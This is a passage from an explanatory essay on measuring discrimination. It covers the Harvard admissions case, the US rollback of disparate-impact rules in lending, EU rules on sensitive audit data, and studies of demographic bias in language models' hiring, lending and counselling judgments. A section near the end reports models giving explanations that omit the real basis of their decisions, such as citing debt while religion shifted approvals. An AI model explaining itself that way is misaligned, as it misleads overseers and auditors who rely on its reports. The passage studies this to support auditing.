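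Card argued that the personal rating contained information from essays and letters that the data didn't otherwise record. If that information favored white applicants, leaving the rating out of the model would cause omitted-variable bias. Arcidiacono replied that Asian American applicants did well on the recorded qualities that usually went with a high personal rating, yet received lower ratings. Alumni interviewers, who had met the applicants, rated Asian American and white applicants about equally. He concluded that race had affected the personal rating, so controlling for that rating would hide part of the penalty against Asian American applicants.

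Both could be partly right, as in the example of the professors. The rating could contain real information about applicants and also be biased. The true penalty would then lie between the estimates with and without the rating.

The trial judge, Allison Burroughs, considered both versions and ruled for Harvard in 2019. She thought the difference in personal ratings might come partly from teachers' and school counsellors' recommendation letters, and she could not rule out some unconscious bias, but she found no intent to discriminate. An appeals court upheld her findings in 2020. Her explanation of the ratings is a good defence to a claim of disparate treatment, but it would be a poor one under Bohren and colleagues' measure of total discrimination, which can include bias in those letters.

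The Supreme Court ruled against Harvard in 2023 without settling the dispute between the economists. In Fagan's summary, the Court found race-based admissions programmes unlawful because they lacked measurable objectives and an end point, used race negatively, and relied on stereotypes. Universities may still consider how race has affected an applicant's life, for instance by crediting the courage of someone who overcame discrimination. Courage is one of the qualities Harvard's personal rating was meant to capture, so I expect arguments about such ratings to return.

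### The federal retreat from disparate impact

In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. A year later, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed it from the regulation that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the main federal law against discrimination in lending. The change took effect on 21 July 2026.

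The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) argues that the act bans discrimination "on the basis of" race and other attributes but does not mention effects. The Fair Housing Act, by contrast, forbids anyone to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race, and the Supreme Court relied on those words in 2015 when it allowed disparate-impact claims in housing. The CFPB also worries that lenders who fear such claims will consider race when they design their policies.

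NCLC replies that the Supreme Court used the phrase "on the basis of" in the Duke Power case itself, and that Congress had that case in mind when it wrote the lending law. The CFPB accepts that congressional reports from the 1970s support this history, but gives more weight to the law's text. The Supreme Court has never decided the question for lending, and judges don't have to accept the agency's reading.

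Courts may soon have to choose. The National Fair Housing Alliance has challenged the rule in Washington, DC. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed another suit in Boston's federal district court on 29 October. These two groups also object to new limits on lending programmes for disadvantaged groups and to a narrower ban on discouraging people from applying.

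Other agencies have moved the same way. The Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims in August (Berry, 2026, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*). Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* describes a proposal, now under White House review, to withdraw the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's decades-old hiring guidelines. Under the guidelines' best-known rule of thumb, an employer should look more closely at any group whose selection rate is below 80% of the highest group's. This test compares raw selection rates, with no controls. An employer with the area lender's figures would fail it, because group B's 48% is only two-thirds of group A's 72%.

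Withdrawing guidelines doesn't repeal the employment law behind them, and workers can still sue. In September, 14 states restated in the state attorneys general's *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections* that federal agencies can't rewrite laws passed by Congress, and that civil rights laws still cover unjustified discriminatory effects as well as intentional discrimination. *As feds retreat, California boosts fair-lending enforcement* (Place, 2026) reports that California's legislature has also passed a bill to strengthen enforcement in lending and housing.

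### What a borrower can still challenge

The new lending rule doesn't fully protect neutral variables. The official commentary still prohibits neutral criteria that work as proxies if someone "designed or applied" them intending to advantage or disadvantage people because of a protected attribute, so the outcome depends on the lender's reason for using a variable.

It is still illegal for the lender that decided by area to choose this rule because it wanted fewer customers from group B. But under the CFPB's reading, the same rule with the same 24-point gap is now lawful if the lender sincerely but wrongly believed that southerners repay less often. So is a rule that an algorithm found in past data without anyone thinking about group. This last case is probably the most common in modern lending, and the old test suited it well because it didn't depend on anyone's state of mind.

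Statistics can still help to prove intent. Fagan asks how a decision-maker can credibly claim innocence when a variable closely tracks race but contributes little to any lawful purpose. Evidence that area doesn't predict repayment would once have defeated the lender's business defence. Now it is a reason to suspect the lender's motives. This is a weaker argument against the lender, especially if a model chose area from among hundreds of variables.

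The case is harder when a lender tests its model, learns that one variable is mostly a proxy for race, and keeps using it. In constitutional cases, the Supreme Court has required proof that officials acted because their action would harm a group, not merely in spite of that harm. If judges interpret the lending rule the same way, knowing about the proxy won't be enough to make the lender liable.

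The change matters less for mortgages because borrowers can still bring disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act. The US housing department proposed repealing its regulation on such claims in January 2026, but the Supreme Court's 2015 decision allowing them rests on the statute. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) predicts the largest effects in credit cards, car finance, personal loans and some business lending. Borrowers in those markets may have to rely on state laws, which vary.

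### Checking for bias with sensitive data

Every audit described so far requires knowing who belongs to which group. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation makes this difficult by restricting the use of "special categories" of data, including ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not on the list, so a European company can check a model for sex bias more easily than for racial bias.

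The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, contains an exception. It requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or score borrowers, to examine their data for bias. Where strictly necessary for detecting and correcting bias, they may process special categories of data. The main conditions are that:

- other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job;
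- the provider limits access to the data and doesn't pass it on to others;
- the provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or when the permitted storage period ends;
- the provider records why it needed the data.

A 2026 amendment, part of the Digital Omnibus package, extended the exception to AI systems that aren't high-risk and to organisations that use AI systems built by others. The exception allows a company to use sensitive data to check a model, but not to make race an input to its decisions about people.

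The lender example shows why an auditor needs the data. Suppose the lender secretly favours group A within each area:

| Approval rate | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 85% | 60% | 80% |
| South | 60% | 35% | 40% |
| Whole city | 80% | 40% | 60% |

An auditor without group data sees only the last column, which is the same for this lender as for the one that ignored group. Suppose the auditor knows from a census that 80% of northern applicants and 20% of southern ones belong to group A, and applies each area's approval rate to both groups. The estimated gap is then 24 points, but the true gap is 40. More seriously, the auditor cannot tell that the lender puts a direct weight of 25 points on group. Better guesses about each person's group would reduce the error, but removing it requires knowing people's actual groups.

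Collecting this data has risks. A leaked list of customers' religions or illnesses could do them serious harm, and a company could use the data to discriminate. Deleting the data and limiting access to it reduce these risks but don't remove them. People who expect discrimination may also be the most likely to refuse to answer, which would bias the audit. An independent body could hold the group data and give the company only the audit results, but someone would still have to collect the data.

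According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, a May 2026 US rule on small-business lending dropped the requirement to report prices, reasons for denial, and the more detailed categories of race and ethnicity. The agency says this removes unnecessary costs that could make credit more expensive. But an auditor who finds a gap in denials will also have less information with which to explain it.

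## Language models judging a person from a description

An auditor can list the inputs of a credit formula and look up the weight on each one. This isn't possible with a language model, which judges a person from a *prompt*, a piece of text such as a job application or a few sentences about a student. Any word in the prompt can affect the result. Nobody decides in advance how much each fact counts, and a fact's influence can change with the rest of the text.

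Researchers have to infer from a model's decisions how much weight it gives each fact about a person. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, generated job candidates for 177 occupations, stated each one's qualifications and demographic group, and asked 29 models whom to hire. Models trained to follow instructions selected women 13% more often than otherwise identical men, Black candidates 8% more often than otherwise identical white ones, and disabled candidates 6% less often than others. Being a woman helped about as much as an extra year of education. Models without that training gave little weight to demographic group, but they also barely responded to qualifications.

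Some candidates had no work experience in their profiles. This hurt women, Black candidates and disabled candidates more than others, which resembles the signal model's prediction that a decision-maker with less information relies more on group membership. The instruction training introduced these extra penalties of roughly 5% to 7%. But supplying the missing experience wouldn't necessarily bring the groups closer together. It would reduce disabled candidates' disadvantage, but it would tend to increase women's lead, since they were already ahead on average.

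### Group membership in ordinary text

Deleting the race column from a table removes at least the explicit record of race, but a text can reveal race in many other ways. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) used 14.8 million prompts to ask three models for advice about health, salaries and legal rights. The prompts signalled the user's race through a first name, a dialect, an earlier conversation or an explicit label. One of the earlier conversations was about converting a Cadillac Escalade to electric power, so even the topic could be part of the signal.

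The researchers measured how each signal changed the answer to each prompt. Different lists of Black names changed the answers in almost the same way, with a correlation of 0.99. But the changes from African American dialect correlated at only about 0.49 with those from other signals that the user was Black. Overall, the kind of signal mattered more than the race it suggested. When GPT-5.2 gave legal advice, some signals produced more favourable answers for Black users than for white users, and others produced less favourable ones. So a language model can have a different direct weight on race for each way of conveying it, and an audit that changes only names measures just one of these weights.

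Huijzer and Chen (2025), in *Discrimination by LLMs*, found a similar difference in an older model, GPT-4o. In English, stating that someone was African-American rather than European-American raised the odds of a favourable decision by about 39%, while only suggesting it through a name raised the odds by about 17%. In Dutch, the figures were 50% and 5%.

A legitimate qualification can also reveal which group a person belongs to. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) added membership of a college's alumni network to anonymised résumés. The models favoured applicants from Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, over applicants from Georgetown and Emory. The colleges also differ in prestige, so this alone doesn't show that the models were responding to race.

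Better evidence came from editing the models' internal activity. Karvonen and Marks used an unrelated set of texts to find the pattern of activity that separated Black from white people, then shifted it to the midpoint between the two groups for every applicant. The edit used no information about colleges, but it also removed most of the college effect. Like the averaged insurance price, it would not correct a model that gave too much weight to a fact for some other reason.

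### Wording that carries no evidence

A model may also react to how someone writes. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) had AI systems rewrite real complaints about financial companies in 36 styles that suggested different ages, places, incomes and levels of education, and told them to keep every fact. Three other systems, or the same models in a separate role, then decided whether the customer should get money.

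Complaints written in styles associated with older, richer and college-educated people did slightly better, but on the 1,000 complaints reserved for the final test, no gap between groups exceeded half a percentage point. Individual decisions were less stable, with two versions of the same complaint leading to different decisions about money 2.6% to 6.3% of the time, depending on the system. GPT-5-mini had the highest rate of disagreement and awarded money in 11.4% of cases. Awarding money at random at that rate would produce different decisions about 20% of the time, so wording and other accidental factors caused nearly a third as much disagreement as random awards would.

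Some rewrites changed facts. Two AI checkers flagged material changes in 3.3% and 11.7% of the rewrites, but excluding the flagged ones barely reduced the disagreement for GPT-4o-mini. Changing the facts, such as by adding a documented bank error, affected all three systems far more than changing the style did.

Priest also tried rewriting every complaint in one plain style before the decision. This reduced GPT-4o-mini's education gap by 94% and its income gap by 87%, but it reversed two gaps in another system and didn't make individual decisions detectably more consistent.

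A model can judge even identical text differently from one run to the next. In *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026) had two recent models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, score the same 572 CVs repeatedly. A typical run dropped about 30% of the candidates on GPT-6 Luna's usual five-person shortlists and 18% of those on GPT-6.1 Sol's. Adding a name or label that signalled sex, ethnicity or origin caused about as much change as running the model again, or less.

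The group signals had no statistically significant effect on either model's average scores or ranks. The largest estimated difference in scores was a third of a point on a 100-point scale. The random variation could still hide a small bias, and an auditor who ran each CV only once might mistake that variation for discrimination.

### Facts about the person

*Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models* (Adamczyk, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether more detail makes models rely less on a person's group. The researchers wrote 900 short descriptions of school students and made 15 versions of each, each with a different label for the student. One label was just "a student", and the others added a race and sex, an economic background or an immigrant background. Six models answered three multiple-choice questions about each version,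 such as whether the student belonged in advanced classes, for a total of 243,000 responses.

The descriptions had nine levels of detail. The barest gave only the label, some added general praise or criticism, and the more concrete ones gave figures such as a grade average of 2.8 and 88% attendance. Scores ran from 1 to 4, and the researchers measured bias as the difference in average score between a student with a group label and "a student". The absolute difference averaged 0.19 with vague descriptions and 0.07 with concrete figures.

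| Type of label | Average bias, label only | Average bias, with middling grades and attendance |
|---|---|---|
| Economic background | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| Race and sex | 0.15 | 0.06 |

Given only a label and asked about students' plans after graduation, the models rated affluent students almost one point higher than low-income ones.

Only the group label differed between versions, so these figures measure the direct effect of group. They fall, as the signal model predicts, but the exact ratio is less certain for two reasons. The measure ignores the direction of a difference, so random variation counts as bias and even an unbiased model would score above zero. Excellent or terrible grades can also push every student towards the same end of a four-point scale, leaving little room for group to matter. The middling grades in the table largely avoid this second problem.

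The design also gives every group the same grades and attendance. In real files, poorer students may miss more school because they have jobs. Adding attendance could then lower their ratings even if the model relied less on the label.

One model, DeepSeek Reasoner, stayed biased. Even when students were described as having middling grades and attendance, it rated those with group labels an average of 0.29 points higher than "a student". This was true of white students as well as minority students, so part of the effect seems to be a reaction to any racial label, which wouldn't necessarily create a gap between races. GPT-5.2 showed the least bias of the six models.

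Some effects reversed instead of shrinking. One question asked whether a student's difficulties came from a lack of effort or from outside circumstances. When the description gave vague praise, the models blamed immigrant and working-class students more than "a student", by 0.25 and 0.23 points. When it gave middling grades and attendance, they were more sympathetic to both groups, by 0.30 and 0.29 points, so the concrete facts made the bias slightly larger.

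Evidence on loans is also mixed. Cook and Kazinnik (2025), in *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, asked five models from 2024 to set interest rates for 197 simulated applicants, each described once as Black and once as white. One prompt gave only credit score and race, while a fuller one added income, loan size, debt ratio and loan-to-value ratio. The table gives the average extra interest for Black applicants in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) and the share of applicants whose rate changed with race.

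| Model | Extra interest, credit score only | Extra interest, fuller application | Rate changed, credit score only | Rate changed, fuller application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59 | 5 | 36% | 22% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 13 | 32 | 16% | 17% |
| Mistral v0.3 | 20 | 14 | 51% | 23% |
| Command R | −97 | 23 | 89% | 35% |
| Command R+ | 10 | 16 | 54% | 42% |

When the prompt contained more financial facts, race changed the rate for fewer applicants in four of the five models. But the average penalty rose in two models, and Command R went from favouring Black applicants to charging them more. The fuller prompt also used different wording, which could account for some of the change.

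When a model's answers become more similar across groups, its internal activity may not. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) gave three small open models professional questions from users who stated their group and, in some versions, their occupation. They measured the reading level of the answers, expecting it to be higher for users the models treated as experts. They also measured how closely the models' internal activity matched a pattern that separated sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" from sentences by beginners.

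Stating a relevant occupation generally narrowed the gaps in reading level, which were mainly between users with high and low incomes. It also reduced the internal variation between groups in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, but often increased it in Gemma-2-9B. The paper is inconsistent about race and sex. Its text describes internal differences for both, but the caption to its main chart reports no significant ones.

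The internal pattern can affect decisions. When Fuentes and Mueller weakened it in Gemma-2-9B, the share of job applicants the model would hire fell from 78% to 53%. However, hiring rates before this change did not differ significantly by race or sex, and Llama-3-8B often had a stronger expertise pattern for candidates it rejected. An internal gap is therefore a reason to test a model in more situations, but it doesn't show that anyone was treated worse.

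### Facts about the setting

Giving a model a student's grades leaves it less to infer about the student. Describing the employer adds no information about a job applicant, but it can change how the model treats applicants from different groups.

Karvonen and Marks began with simple hiring prompts that told models not to discriminate, and found almost no bias. They then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its public careers page, but kept the résumés and the instructions against bias the same. Adding details about Meta increased Mistral Small 24B's gap in interview rates from 2 to 11 percentage points in favour of Black applicants. Across all models and settings, gaps reached 12 points and consistently favoured Black and female applicants. Removing phrases about diversity from Meta's description made little difference.

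The effects were hard to predict. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. Asking for reasoning first removed the gaps, but they returned when the prompt also said to accept only the top 10% of candidates. (The researchers used Claude 3.5 Sonnet for that last test because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone.)

Some of this bias may have been there already. Suppose a model's scores for equally qualified applicants average 60, with a standard deviation of 10, and it adds 2 points for one group. If everyone above 40 gets an interview, the bonus creates a gap of about 1 percentage point in interview rates, because nearly everyone passes. If the pass mark is 60, the same bonus creates a gap of about 8 percentage points. A setting that raises the pass mark can therefore reveal a bias that was hard to see when the mark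 was low. An auditor can check for this by comparing the scores as well as the yes-or-no decisions.

In *Contextual StereoSet*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) varied the setting more systematically, changing the place, year, style and audience in the prompt. They asked models to choose which of three statements, one of them a stereotype, most people would consider typical. In their most detailed test, of six models and 360 settings, a prompt set in 1990 produced up to 9 percentage points more stereotyped choices than one set in 2030. Presenting the statement as gossip raised the rate of stereotyped choices by 3 to 7 points in five of the models. Describing the audience as unlike the speaker raised it by 13 points in DeepSeek v3.2.

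These results show that the setting can increase or reduce bias. Basu and Chakraborty also tested three of the models without a place or year, and adding a setting lowered those models' rates of stereotyped choices by 3 to 17 points on average. Their question also measures what a model predicts about other people's beliefs. Their small lending test has the same problem. Claude Haiku always chose a Lutheran family's application in "California 1970" and a Hindu family's in "Dearborn 2024", but the prompt asked which application most loan officers would approve, so a model could be describing past discrimination accurately. A lender who used that answer to decide who gets a loan would be discriminating.

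### Explanations that leave out group

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues published early evidence that the reasoning a model writes out can fail to reflect how it reached its answer, so an auditor may not find the real basis of a decision there. Karvonen and Marks found the same problem in hiring. They looked at 63 résumés where changing the applicant's apparent race or sex had changed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision, and none of the model's explanations cited either attribute as a factor.

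Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search for such cases in hiring, lending and university admissions. Their method works as follows:

1. An AI system reads some applications and suggests facts that might influence decisions.
2. It writes two versions of each application that differ in one of those facts.
3. The model under test decides on both versions and gives its reasons.
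4. The researchers report a hidden bias if the decisions shift significantly in one direction and no more than 30% of the explanations for changed decisions cite the fact as a reason.

Two loan applications differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one, citing the applicant's debt-to-income ratio, and approved the other, citing good credit that outweighed the same ratio. Across 2,500 applications, it approved the minority-religion versions 3.7 percentage points more often, and only 12.4% of its explanations for changed decisions cited religion.

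The debt ratio was real and relevant, so a reviewer who saw either explanation alone would have had little reason to object. Such an explanation could also mislead a statistical audit. Suppose a model approves 80 of 100 applications in one version and 76 of the same 100 in the other, and gives "too much debt" as the reason for every rejection. An auditor who controls for whether the model labeled the debt excessive will find no gap, because the model rejected every application with that label and approved every one without it. The label is a tainted variable, like a biased academic rank. Controlling for the debt ratio itself would leave the 4-point gap in place, since the ratio is the same in both versions.

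A model may mention a person's demographic group without using it to decide. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned demographic facts far more often than the other models, sometimes to call them irrelevant to the loan. Arcuschin and colleagues found 30 hidden biases in the other six models. Grok's decisions showed no significant effect for 17 of them. For another 10, Grok's explanations mentioned the relevant fact too often for the bias to count as hidden.

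The search can miss biases that the AI system doesn't suggest. When the researchers secretly instructed a model to be biased, their method found 85% of the planted biases. On the loan task, a model trained to reason at length had as many hidden biases as a similar model without that training. Longer reasoning therefore doesn't necessarily give an auditor a more accurate account of the decision.

### The same loan request in three versions

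Suppose a lender wants to know whether a language model treats groups A and B fairly. It writes many loan requests and gives each a name typical of one group or the other. The first version contains only the name and the amount requested. The second adds income and repayment history, and the third also adds a neighbourhood in the north or south of the city. The lender runs each version many times to average out random variation. These are invented results:

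| Information in the request | Approved with A name | Approved with B name | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name only | 60% | 50% | 10 points |
| Name, income and repayment history | 71% | 69% | 2 points |
| The same, plus a northern address | 80% | 79% | 1 point |
| The same, plus a southern address | 60% | 59% | 1 point |

The lender measures how much the model relies on group by changing only the name in the request. The gap falls from 10 points to 2 when the request includes income and repayment history, so the model is relying less on what the name suggests. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) describes a larger test of this kind, with 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that match on financial details but have names associated with different races.

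Changing only the name can't reveal hidden bias based on the neighbourhood, because both versions have the same address. To detect it, the lender has to change the address and keep the name and finances fixed. Here, moving an applicant from north to south lowers the chance of approval by 20 percentage points.

The lender then gives each group the addresses its members really have. If 80% of group A and 20% of group B live in the north, the model approves 76% of group A and 63% of group B. The gap between applicants with the same income and repayment history was 2 points before the lender added neighbourhoods, and now it is 13. A report that compared only people in the same neighbourhood would show a gap of only 1 point.

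As with the lender that decided by area, whether that report makes an unfair disparity look fair depends largely on whether southerners repay less often than northerners with the same finances.

The lender can also test whether the model treats the address as a sign of group. It can submit the same requests with addresses from two neighbourhoods that have similar house prices and default rates but different shares of group B. If the model approves fewer requests from the neighbourhood where more of group B live, it is probably using the address as a proxy for group, even if every explanation it writes is about income.
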